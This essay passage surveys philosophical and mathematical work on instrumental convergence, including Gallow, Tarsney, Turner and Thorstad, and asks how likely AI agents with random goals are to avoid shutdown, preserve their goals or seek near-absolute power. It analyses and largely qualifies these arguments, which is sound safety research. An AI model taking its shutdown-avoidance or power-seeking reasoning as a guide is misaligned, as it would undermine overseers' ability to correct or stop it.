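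Gallow expects the mechanism to carry over to many other decisions, though not all. He imagines a Sia who wants only to press a button as often as possible, when pressing it changes what she wants. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author go further, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow judges the change by the desires Sia has beforehand. If rationality does not require her to protect those desires, the 2/3 is weaker evidence about what a rational agent would do.

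Gallow finds a similar bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. In a game he calls Take or Wait, a different prize is on offer each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. If there are five prizes and their values are identically distributed, she takes the first with probability only 1/5, although she has an even chance of preferring it to any given later prize.

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent handles a series of choices, and Gallow shows that the bias exists on both leading views. A "resolute" agent settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and only one of the five plans takes the first prize. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will choose later and treats that as fixed, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other four. The two views can give different answers in more complicated decisions, and Gallow does not claim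 that the bias is always equally strong on both.

A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow's example is a repeated game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round that kills her with probability 1/6. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If the game lasts at most two rounds and her desires come from a normal distribution, she plays the first round with a probability of about 64 per cent, because two of her three plans start with playing. A longer game would raise this probability.

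### Bostrom's list and the argument for catastrophe

Gallow finds support for one of the five means that Bostrom lists, preserving one's goals, and none for the other four: self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technology and resources. He concludes that in some decisions Sia, a superintelligence with random desires, is no more likely to pursue these four than not. This is an existential claim about decisions. Gallow puts probabilities on desires but not on decisions, because he knows of no natural way to do so. His result is therefore compatible with Sia seeking resources in nearly all the situations that a real system would face, but someone who believes she would do this has to describe those situations.

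Gallow thinks the biases he finds support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. An act counts as favoured in his sense if its probability exceeds 1/n, where n is the number of acts available, so when there are many acts, a favoured one can still be very unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. The biases may also conflict. Killing everyone might remove a threat to Sia's desires and future options, but other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions on her, so a future without them might offer her fewer choices. Humans might also help her get what she wants. And Gallow has granted, for the sake of argument, that Sia has desires and that without careful design they would be random.

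Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Gallow and say that the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments is still under investigation. They add that an AI system could want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, much as a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses Gallow's work to argue that an agent that values its options need not disempower humans to keep them.

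### Whole plans and first moves

Readers of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, criticized how he uses his result about pairs of acts. For a resolute agent, the "acts" are complete plans. One critic compared a plan of a million small changes to the world with a plan that first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Sia may be equally likely to prefer either plan, but nearly all the plans that come out best might begin by improving technology, and Bostrom's thesis is about that first step.

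A simple example shows that the critic's two statements are compatible. An agent can either upgrade a dial or wait, and then it turns the dial once, up or down. The dial moves ten notches if it has been upgraded and one if it hasn't. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want the dial as high as possible or as low as possible. It is as likely to prefer "upgrade, then up" to "wait, then up" as the reverse. But it always upgrades, because it can then move the dial ten notches in the direction it wants instead of one.

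This agent's values violate Gallow's independence condition, since anyone who learns that it likes +1 better than −1 can infer that it likes +10 best. If the four histories had independent, identically distributed values, upgrading would be part of the best plan only half the time. Under independence, extra control over the dial gives no advantage unless it also adds plans or makes their results more certain. Several readers objected to the condition, saying that worlds with shared features should have similar values.

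Gallow replied that two biases work against each other in the critic's case. If an early move opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be larger. The critic answered that making every result certain and keeping the number of available actions fixed would remove both biases and leave only the advantage of larger changes. Gallow asked readers who rejected his distribution which one they would use instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of, as a charitable reading of Bostrom.

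### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

Tarsney avoids choosing a single distribution. His agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events, and each path ends in one of at least three final outcomes. Utility depends only on the final outcome, so different paths to the same outcome have the same utility. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice, possibly by randomizing, and so gives a lottery over outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility. It is certain that its utility function will not change, so Gallow's question about preserving desires does not arise.

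Tarsney calls a utility function "randomly generated" if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling the outcomes leaves it unchanged. It must give some probability to every region, however small, of the space of utility functions. And it must give probability zero to functions that assign the same number to every outcome, because an agent with such a function in effect has no goals. Tarsney does not require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

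He then considers an agent that has to choose between two positions in a tree and tosses a coin if they are equally good. A way of ranking positions can be convergent in three senses, from weakest to strongest:

- Weakly convergent: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one.
- Strictly convergent: the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
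- Absolutely convergent: the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

The statement must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

### Four ways to rank positions by power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes, and he makes "wide range" precise in four ways.

| Ranking | X gives more power than Y when | Probability of choosing X |
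|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and others besides | More than 1/2 |
| Interiority | X offers all of Y's lotteries and every lottery close to them | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | After some relabelling of outcomes, X offers all of Y's lotteries and others besides | At least 1/2 |
| Permuted interiority | After some relabelling of outcomes, X offers all of Y's lotteries and every lottery close to them | More than 1/2 |

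The result for interiority holds for any distribution over utility functions that excludes constant ones. If a utility function is not constant, moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves on the best lottery that Y offers, and X offers the improved lottery too. Every non-constant utility function therefore favours X.

With inclusion, the agent can do from X whatever it could do from Y, so X is at least as good as Y for every utility function. If X also offers a lottery that Y does not, X is strictly better for some functions. By a standard theorem of geometry, some utility function ranks this lottery above everything Y offers, and so do slightly different functions. The distribution only has to give these functions some positive probability. The claim that the agent is more likely to choose X therefore follows from an "every" claim and a "some" claim.

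The permuted rankings depend on exchangeability, much as the orbit theorems depend on relabelling states. Permuted inclusion can leave two options equally likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's example, the first option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The second offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first option's lottery into the first of these, so the second option gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses the first option, an agent with the opposite preference chooses the second, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have chosen the second option without it.

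Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its value trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful in the same way as free birthday candles. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but thinks they have important consequences. An agent may give something up or take risks to reach a position that ranks higher by inclusion, and it will always take a small enough risk to reach one that ranks higher by interiority.

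The results also give some support to means for which Gallow found none. If an agent could stay alive, do nothing and get the same lottery it would get by dying, then surviving leaves it every lottery that dying would, and usually more. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney considers the case for resources weaker, because it assumes that money or computing power helps with any goal. He says all three cases are idealized, because real choices nearly always rule out some possibilities that another choice would leave open.

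### Positions that no ranking can compare

Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can be convergent, even in the weakest sense. Suppose there are three outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

An agent that is easy to please has utility 1 for two outcomes and 0 for the third. Striking out the bad outcome is worth 1 to it, and raising a good one is worth 4/5. An agent that is hard to please has utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other two. Striking out a bad outcome is worth 1/2 to it, and raising the good one is worth 3/5. A distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions can put nearly all its weight on utility functions very close to either kind. An agent drawn from a distribution concentrated near the first kind will almost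 certainly choose to strike out an outcome, and one drawn from a distribution concentrated near the second will almost certainly choose to raise one. Any ranking of the two options will therefore be wrong for one of these distributions.

The options become comparable once we know more about the distribution of utilities. For example, if the three utilities are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, the agent strikes out an outcome with probability 2/3. But this probability depends on the assumed distribution, and Tarsney argues that no concept of power that does without such an assumption can both rank every pair of positions and predict choices. He leaves such quantitative results to future work.

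### Absolute power

The difficulty shrinks for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No position offers a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goals are. Real agents will hardly ever have absolute power, but expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive.

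Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected utility maximizers, unless seeking it requires great sacrifices or their prospects without it are already very good. He expects instrumental convergence to predict much more about an AI agent with a good chance of such power than about an agent in a world like ours. In our world, even the most powerful people cannot hope for near-absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

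### One tree, two answers

A small decision tree illustrates the difference between the two philosophers. The agent can either take control and choose A, B or C, or leave the choice to a fair draw among them.

In Tarsney's model, taking control gives absolute power, and the draw, which gives each of the three outcomes equal probability, lies in the interior of what control offers. The best of three numbers is greater than their average unless all three are equal, so a random agent takes control with probability 1. If we scale the utilities so that the best outcome has 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, the draw is worth (1 + m)/3. A gamble that gives the worst outcome with probability p, and control otherwise, is worth 1 − p, so it is better than the draw whenever p is below (2 − m)/3. Since m is at most 1, every agent in this tree would accept any risk of the worst outcome below one third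 to take control.

In Gallow's model, getting A by choice and getting A by a draw are different worlds, and Sia may value them differently. She compares the highest of the three values for choosing with the average of the three values for the draw. If all six values are sampled independently from one normal distribution, the probability that she takes control is about 81 per cent. Three of her four plans take control, so counting plans would give 75 per cent, and the rest comes from her bias against leaving things to chance. Under Gallow's four basic conditions, the probability that the draw is best is always at least 12.5 per cent, so no ranking in his model can be absolutely convergent.

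Tarsney anticipates this and accepts that if agents can care about their own actions, we can never be certain that they will take a particular action. But he argues that as long as we know nothing about their preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Agents might therefore still seek power more often than not, which is consistent with the 81 per cent figure.

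They also differ on how high the probability of power-seeking has to be to justify concern. Gallow stresses that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives without being likely, and he wants empirical work on what future systems will desire. Tarsney says a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more useful to know how often such an agent would seek power when success is unlikely and failure would be bad for the agent. Neither he nor Gallow calculates this.

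Tarsney also does not claim that seeking power means taking it from others. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others would be a convergent goal, and he does not argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

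## What the utility function is defined over

Gallow and Tarsney give different answers for the same decision tree because Gallow treats the agent's own acts as part of the outcome and Tarsney does not. The choice of domain affects both existential and typical claims. Shah's construction works for any fixed policy because it uses a utility function over whole histories. Turner has shown that defining utility over whole histories can also remove the tendency to stay on.

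### Four histories or three end states

Suppose the agent at the fork always acts twice, first pressing Off or On and then Left or Right. After On, Left leads to A and Right leads to B. After Off, the second press has no effect. This gives four histories: Off-Left, Off-Right, On-Left and On-Right.

If a utility function assigns each of the four histories its own value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each history is best with probability 1/4. Two histories begin with Off and two with On, so each first action is best with probability 1/2. An observer who knows only that the agent maximizes such a function can't predict its first action better than chance.

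If the function assigns values to end states instead, Off-Left and Off-Right must share a value because they end in the same state. That leaves three independent values, and staying on is best with probability 2/3. The agent's buttons and their effects are the same in both versions, so the tendency to favor staying on comes entirely from merging the two histories after Off. Merging the two histories after On instead would make switching off best with probability 2/3, and merging both pairs would return the probability to 1/2.

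The figure of 1/2 also depends on the agent having a second button to press after Off. If switching off ended its activity, there would be only three histories, and staying on would be best with probability 2/3 even for utility functions over histories. Gallow's Sia, whose desires also cover her own acts, tends to keep her options open for the same reason.

### Counting histories in Turner's proof

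Turner proves the general result with an agent that looks at a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions don't change what it sees. Turner asks whether utility functions tend to favour flipping pixel 1 or pixel 2 first.

A small version has an image of four white pixels and three steps. The answer depends on the utility function's domain. The table shows this for values drawn independently from one continuous distribution.

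| Domain | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Probability that pixel 2 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-observation histories | 16 | 16 | 1/2 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| Final states | 1 | 7 | 7/8 |

An action-observation history records every action and every image. After either first move, the agent acts twice more, with four options each time, so each first move leads to 16 histories. Swapping these two sets of histories pairs each utility function that favours pixel 1 with one that favours pixel 2, so every orbit contains equal numbers of both kinds.

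An observation history records only the images. A dead agent sees the same images whatever it does, so its 16 histories merge into one, while a living agent's images show every flip, so its 16 histories stay distinct. The utility of each distinct history can be swapped with that of the one history that follows death, and by the argument of Turner and Tadepalli, at least 16/17 of the utility functions in every orbit favour pixel 2 or are indifferent.

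The last row assumes that the final state lasts forever and that the agent maximizes its average reward, so only the final image and whether the agent is alive matter. Flipping the same pixel twice undoes the change, and two different flips give the same image in either order, so only seven final images are possible after pixel 2. The tendency to avoid dying is weaker than for observation histories, and the gap grows with the number of steps. With ten steps, at most one in 262,145 functions over observation histories favours dying, compared with at most one in nine over final states. Turner infers that giving a powerful agent a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward function.

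The result on action-observation histories assumes a finite number of steps, a deterministic environment, and the same number of available actions at every step, even after the agent dies. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally and that its utility function can assign any value to any complete history. Turner expects no interesting tendency in random environments either, but did not prove this.

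A slight tendency can appear there. Suppose an agent first chooses between an action that leads to a fixed observation and one that leads to a coin toss whose result it sees, and then chooses between two further actions. If the histories have utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the action without the coin toss is best with probability 19/36, about 53 per cent.

A reader of Turner's proof pointed to a chess experiment in which some options lead to more continuations than others. Programmers gave an engine an evaluation function that assigned arbitrary numbers to positions, yet deeper searches consistently beat shallower ones when the engine played against itself. The deeper version tended to choose moves that left its own pieces more legal moves, because each additional continuation was another chance of finding a high number. An engine that looked only one move ahead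 would not have this tendency, because each legal move would lead to exactly one number.

The name of a domain can be misleading about how many different histories it treats as the same. Turner notes that if an agent's observations include its latest action, its observation histories hold as much information as its action-observation histories. The same is nearly true of world states when the agent can see everything and the world never loses information about its past, because each state then reveals the actions that led to it. Shah, like Ngo, doubts that describing world states in full detail can rescue coherence arguments.

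### From utility functions to preferences

Coherence arguments are about preferences, whereas the power-seeking theorems count utility functions. In another essay, Turner connects the two by relabelling the outcomes in a preference ordering. Let φ be a permutation of the outcomes, and let φ(L) be the lottery that gives each outcome φ(o) the probability that L gives o. The permuted ordering ranks L below M exactly when the original ordering ranks φ(L) below φ(M).

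Turner's lemma is that if a utility function u represents the original ordering, then u′(o) = u(φ(o)) represents the permuted one. The proof needs only the definition of expected utility:

expected u of φ(L) = Σ L(o) · u(φ(o)) = expected u′ of L,

where L(o) is the probability of o under L. Comparing φ(L) with φ(M) by u therefore gives the same result as comparing L with M by u′.

Suppose an agent has u(A) = 1, u(Off) = 0.7 and u(B) = 0, and φ swaps A and Off. The permuted ordering puts Off first, with u′(Off) = 1, u′(A) = 0.7 and u′(B) = 0. A lottery that gives A or B with equal probability has an expected u′ of 0.35. The swap turns it into a lottery that gives Off or B with equal probability, which has an expected u of 0.35.

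Each orbit of coherent preference orderings thus matches an orbit of utility functions, and the matching members favour the same lotteries. If at least three quarters of the utility functions in an orbit favour avoiding shutdown, so do at least three quarters of the preference orderings in the matching orbit.

Turner concludes that, in settings where the power-seeking theorems apply, learning that an agent has coherent preferences over outcomes should make us think it more likely to stay alive and keep its options open. Learning that it has coherent preferences over action-observation histories gives no evidence about its behaviour, because equal numbers of preference orderings over histories favour each action. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, thought this difference gave a plausible formal substitute for the intuitive distinction between goal-directed agents and other agents.

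How much an observer can infer from coherence over outcomes depends on what else the agent might have been. In the two-step example, a coherent agent is more likely to stay on than one that presses buttons at random, if every member of an orbit is equally probable. But an agent that picks one of the three end states at random and goes there also stays on with probability 2/3, although it has no stable preferences. Seeing the agent stay on is therefore some evidence that it steers towards end states, but no evidence that it ranks them coherently.

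### The no-free-lunch theorems

Research on search algorithms contains a close parallel. A search algorithm looks for a good point in a finite set by evaluating one point at a time, and it can use earlier values to choose the next point. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem showing that all such algorithms that never evaluate the same point twice do equally well on average over all possible functions from points to values, with equal weight on each function.

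Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, use an example with four points, each with the value 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible functions. Suppose an algorithm looking for a 1 finds a 0 at the first point. Of the eight functions still possible, four have a 1 and four have a 0 at each of the other three points, so there is no reason to try one of those points before another.

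A later theorem, which *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) credits to Schumacher and colleagues, covers smaller classes of functions. All algorithms do equally well on average over a class if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the values of any function in the class among its points gives a function that is also in the class. The key, according to *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021), is that even if an algorithm knows how many untested points have each value, every arrangement of those values remains equally likely.

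The four functions with a single 1 form a closed class. Any algorithm needs 2.5 evaluations on average to find the 1. If we remove the function whose 1 is at the fourth point, the class is no longer closed. An algorithm that leaves the fourth point until last then needs 2 evaluations on average, while one that starts there needs 3.

The same is true of utility functions over the four button-pressing histories. If a class contains every rearrangement of values among the histories, neither Off nor On has an advantage as a first move. A class that requires Off-Left and Off-Right to have equal values does not contain every rearrangement. The values 5, 5, 2 and 0 meet the requirement, but swapping the second and third gives 5, 2, 5 and 0, which do not. The parallel with search is inexact because a search algorithm is not given the function it explores, whereas Turner's agent knows its utility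 function and only the observer is uncertain about it.

Igel and Toussaint extend the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All algorithms do equally well exactly when any two functions that have the same values in a different arrangement are equally probable. Tarsney requires this same property, exchangeability, of his distributions over utility functions. He can still derive tendencies because he applies it to final outcomes, and many histories can lead to the same one.

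Closed classes are rare. Igel and Toussaint prove a formula for their share in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. By that formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty classes of functions from four points to two values are closed, and with eight points the share is about 4 in 10⁷⁵. These shares count every class equally, and Igel and Toussaint recognize that the closed classes might still be the ones that matter in practice.

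They think this is unlikely because points in real problems usually have neighbours, and realistic functions rarely jump from the lowest value to the highest between neighbouring points. A class that excludes such jumps is not closed under rearrangement, because some rearrangement of a function's values would put the lowest and highest side by side. Gallow's readers objected to his independence condition on similar grounds.

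When a class is not closed, some algorithms do better than others by some measure, but the theorem does not identify which ones. Similarly, showing that real goals do not treat all histories alike does not show that those goals favour staying on. Showing that requires knowing which histories the agent treats as equivalent.

### Whether the domain is an extra assumption

In October 2021, Shah returned to coherence arguments in the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly digest of research. He said he was not against formal work on what agents are like, but that coherence arguments need some further assumption, such as the existence of a resource that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. Under such an assumption, some different outcomes count as the same. For example, an agent that cares about money only for what it can buy is indifferent between two outcomes that differ only in how much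 money is left over.

Turner replied that coherence arguments are sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent over. Shah called that an assumption, and not an obviously true one. Turner answered that every coherence argument already specifies its domain, so he had not added anything. Shah thought they were now disagreeing about the word "assumption", and suggested splitting the argument into two steps:

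- Some premise, not yet stated, implies that a superintelligent AI is coherent over outcomes based on states of the world.
- Coherence over such outcomes implies that the AI will pursue convergent instrumental goals.

Turner's theorems support the second step as a tendency rather than a strict implication. Shah wants arguments that people have a real chance of building an agent that causes an existential catastrophe, so he also needs the first step. He and Turner do not disagree about the mathematics here.

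A reviewer of Shah's original essay thought Shah made the missing premise sound harder to find than it is, since limited resources are everywhere and even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use them efficiently. Shah agreed that for a particular system it is often easy to say what counts as a resource, and that coherence theorems then have content. He objected to applying them to an AI system when all we know about it is that it is intelligent.

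John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, tries to base the premise on the structure of the world. An agent can control many things near it, but only a few of them affect anything far away. In a strategy game, players create and destroy units and buildings, but over a long game their resource counts determine most of what happens. Agents that want to control distant things will therefore compete for the same few nearby ones. If Wentworth is right, many different local situations have the same distant effects, so the structure of the world accounts for much of the merging. But this helps predict an agent's behaviour only if the agent cares about distant effects.

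Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, argues that one must show that outcomes matter to an agent before arguing that a highly competent version of it will show instrumental convergence. His counterexample is an agent that wants to avoid all planning and take random actions from moment to moment. However competent it was, it would not need to gain resources or protect itself to satisfy that desire.

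Byrnes was responding to Yudkowsky, who thought that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. Training that grades an AI system on later outcomes penalizes strategies that go in circles, and natural selection penalizes them in organisms too. Byrnes agrees that this is a good reason to expect some AI systems to care about outcomes, especially since developers already train them for results. But he regards it as a prediction about developers, which no coherence theorem can provide.

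Byrnes illustrated the gap with a pretend stock market in a school, where the students don't care how much play money they end up with but love seeing their favourite funny numbers on the ticker. They would pass up obvious profits without being incoherent by their own standards. Another participant replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded coherently. Byrnes answered that the dispute is about whether AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes.

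An agent might care about both its actions and their results. One participant in these debates argued that preferences about the future need not concern a single moment, and that coherence arguments start to fail only when preferences about immediate actions are stronger than those about the future. The two-step example suggests a more gradual change. Suppose the value of each history is the sum of two numbers, one for its end state and one for the history itself, all drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Staying on is then best with a probability of about 55 per cent. This probability moves towards 2/3 as the end states are given more weight, and towards 1/2 as the histories are.

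## Which measure over utility functions is used

Fixing the domain determines what counts as an outcome, but not how much weight to give each utility function over those outcomes. In the fork with end states Off, A and B, staying on was best with probability 2/3 under one distribution and 1/3 under another. Depending on the distribution, this probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1, even if no utility function is ruled out in advance.

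### How free the answer is

An observer who wants to keep an open mind might choose a prior with full support, which gives positive probability to every open region of utility functions. A region is open if small enough changes to the values of any function in it leave that function in the region. For each of Off, A and B, the functions that make that option strictly best form an open region. For example, if u(Off) exceeds both other values by 0.1, changing each value by less than 0.05 leaves Off strictly best.

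If a property holds throughout one open region of utility functions and fails throughout another, then for any p strictly between 0 and 1, some prior with full support gives the property probability p.

To prove this, start with any prior that has full support, such as independent normal draws for each outcome, and let q be the probability it gives the property. The set of functions with the property and the set without it both have positive probability, so q lies strictly between 0 and 1. Multiply the weight of every function that has the property by p/q, and the weight of every other function by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The weights still add up to 1, and the property now has probability p. Both multipliers are positive, so every region that had positive probability still does.

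If the utilities in the fork are drawn independently from one normal distribution, Off is best with probability 1/3. To raise this probability to 0.9, the observer multiplies the weight of the functions that make Off best by 2.7 and the weight of the others by 0.15. To lower the probability to 0.01, the observer uses multipliers of 0.03 and 1.485 instead.

"Most" has a meaning distinct from "some" and "every" only if the choice of priors is restricted. If it means "more than half under some prior with full support", a single open region of functions with the property is enough to establish the claim. This is hardly more than an existential claim, since it requires only one function that has the property and keeps it under small changes. If "most" means "more than half under every prior with full support", a single open region of exceptions refutes the claim, which makes it almost as strong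 as a claim about every function.

One way to limit the effect of the choice of measure is to cap how much two observers can disagree. Suppose that, for any two regions of utility functions, their ratios of the first region's weight to the second's differ by at most a factor of r. Then their odds on any property also differ by at most a factor of r. If r is 2, odds of 2 to 1 for staying on can fall to evens. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million favours immediate death in Pac-Man. That claim is much more robust, because r would have to be about a million to bring the odds against favouring immediate death down to evens.

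### What symmetry adds

Another way is to require an exchangeable prior, one that stays the same when outcomes are relabelled. Drawing from such a prior is equivalent to drawing a list of values and then assigning them to the outcomes by a random shuffle. Every arrangement of the list is equally likely, and together the arrangements form an orbit. The probability that a utility function has some property is therefore the average share of an orbit that has it. If at least three quarters of every orbit favour avoiding shutdown or are indifferent, then a utility function drawn from any exchangeable prior will favour avoiding shutdown or be indifferent with probability at least 3/4.

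The results that Turner and colleagues prove "for most" distributions also hold for every exchangeable distribution, because permuting the states leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has no other members. The most familiar case is independent and identically distributed rewards, but the rewards may also depend on one another. For example, one state chosen uniformly at random could have a reward of 1 while all the others have 0.

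In the fork, every exchangeable prior without ties gives Off a probability of exactly 1/3. This holds whether the values are uniform, normal or dominated by occasional huge numbers, so an observer needn't know how strongly agents tend to care about things. Exchangeability settles less when the options are lotteries. In Tarsney's choice between eliminating one outcome and raising the probability of another, some exchangeable priors make it almost certain that an agent prefers the first option, while others make it almost certain that it prefers the second.

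Counting the members of an orbit already assumes this symmetry, because it gives them equal weight. Turner and colleagues write, "we have endowed each orbit with the counting measure". Anyone who infers "probably" from "most of the orbit" therefore needs a reason to think that each outcome is equally likely to be the one an agent values most.

### Three departures from symmetry

Small changes to the symmetric prior can remove the majority for staying on. First, suppose A and B always have the same value, because the agent doesn't care about whatever distinguishes them. There are then only two independent values to compare, and Off is best half the time. Partial similarity has a partial effect. If all three values are normal with the same mean and variance, Off is independent of the others, and A and B have correlation ρ, the probability that Off is best is

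1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π).

The probability that shutdown is the best option depends on ρ, the correlation between the utilities of A and B. It is 1/4 when ρ is −1, so that A and B are perfect opposites, 1/3 when ρ is 0, about 0.45 when ρ is 0.9, and 1/2 when ρ is 1. Having a choice between A and B favors staying on to the extent that the agent might value them differently.

Second, suppose a share w of the prior consists of functions that make Off best, perhaps because designers try to build agents that accept shutdown, while the rest of the prior is exchangeable. Off is then best with probability

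w + (1 − w)/3,

which exceeds 1/2 once w exceeds 1/4. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of two, w would have to exceed about 49.5 per cent. But the probability of Off can never fall below w, however many alternatives there are. If designers succeed in 1 per cent of cases, a count that puts shutdown at one in a million is wrong by a factor of at least ten thousand.

Thorstad makes a related point with an everyday example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Of the two ways to assign these values to the two acts, one favours robbery. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values favour a crime. Yet adding crimes to the list does little to make him more likely to be someone who would commit one.

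Third, suppose the agent can choose between k variants of Off, whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution as those of A and B. One of the variants is then best with probability k/(k + 2), which is 1/2 for two variants and 5/6 for ten. Equivalently, we can keep a single state Off and set its value to the highest of k draws. So a prior that is symmetric over the full list of outcomes becomes asymmetric when the variants are treated as one outcome. Merging or splitting histories changes the probabilities in the same way.

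### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the splitting of outcomes to object to Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single shutdown state in their junction example with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. The theorem that favours larger sets of options then implies that, for most distributions over reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room. Dreamland's states could stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

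Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could easily remove the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but thinks defenders who give it must give up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If a thousand states of counting sheep deserve no more weight than one shutdown state, then shutdown being a single state in the model is not much evidence that it is unlikely.

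In the simplified fork, a Dreamland with 998 independently valued states would be the best choice with probability 99.8 per cent. That probability would fall to 1/3 if every utility function gave all those states the same value. The states and moves are the same in both cases.

### Bertrand's chord and the best reply

This is a version of an old problem with the principle of indifference, which treats alternatives as equally probable if we know of no reason to expect one rather than another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle but was critical of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). The problem is that we can often divide the same possibilities into alternatives in several ways.

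In 1888, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. There are three well-known answers:

- If we throw a long stick across the circle, so that the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, the answer is 1/2. The chord is long when this distance is less than half the radius.
- If we drop two pebbles on the circumference and join them, the answer is 1/3. With one pebble at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the opposite third of the circumference.
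- If we drop one pebble inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4. The pebble must land inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Symmetry between directions does not determine which procedure to use, because all three treat every direction alike. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that, for any answer from 0 to 1, some distribution with this symmetry gives that answer. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that further symmetries single out one solution. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) disputes this, arguing that one can express the same symmetries mathematically in different ways, depending on how one selects the chord, and so obtain each of the rival answers.

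The best reply separates the question of which procedure produces the chord from the question of what "at random" means for that procedure. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, addresses the second question by averaging over all the ways of throwing the stick. Each way is a probability distribution over where the stick lands, so the average needs a second-order distribution over these distributions. The philosopher N. Shackel had objected that this only moves the problem up a level, since there are many second-order distributions and each choice would need its own justification. Sassoli de Bianchi answers that different second-order distributions need not lead to different results. If we divide the range of positions into cells of equal length, and the second-order distribution treats the cells alike, then every cell has the same average probability.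 These averages add up to 1, so the resulting average is uniform for every such second-order distribution.

The same reasoning works for an observer who is unsure which measure over utility functions to use, as long as the observer treats the outcomes alike. In the version of the fork where one end state has a wider range of values than the others, Off is best with probability 2/3 if it is that state and 1/6 if it is not. If the observer thinks each of the three states is equally likely to have the wider range, the probability that Off is best is (2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6)/3 = 1/3, the same as under a single exchangeable prior.

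The reply does not determine which cells count as equal. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no probability distribution can stay the same both when we rearrange equal cells and when we change their lengths arbitrarily. He concludes that the lengths must come from a physical model of what is being thrown. In the fork, no prior without ties can treat Off, A and B alike and also treat all four options alike when Off is split into two variants, since the first requires a probability of 1/3 for Off and the second requires 1/2.

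A defender of Turner and colleagues can use this to answer Thorstad. She can accept that a Dreamland full of sheep deserves little more weight than one state, and still count many outcomes outside it. If agents mostly care about the world beyond their own circuits, every state in Dreamland has the same value for them, whereas staying active lets them choose among worlds they value differently. Teaching such agents about Dreamland would not tempt them, so the danger would remain. But this answer relies on a claim about what agents care about, which the diagram of states cannot establish. Thorstad can fairly count that as a concession, because he concludes more broadly that arguments for power-seeking need substantial assumptions about agents' motivations.

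### Maximum entropy

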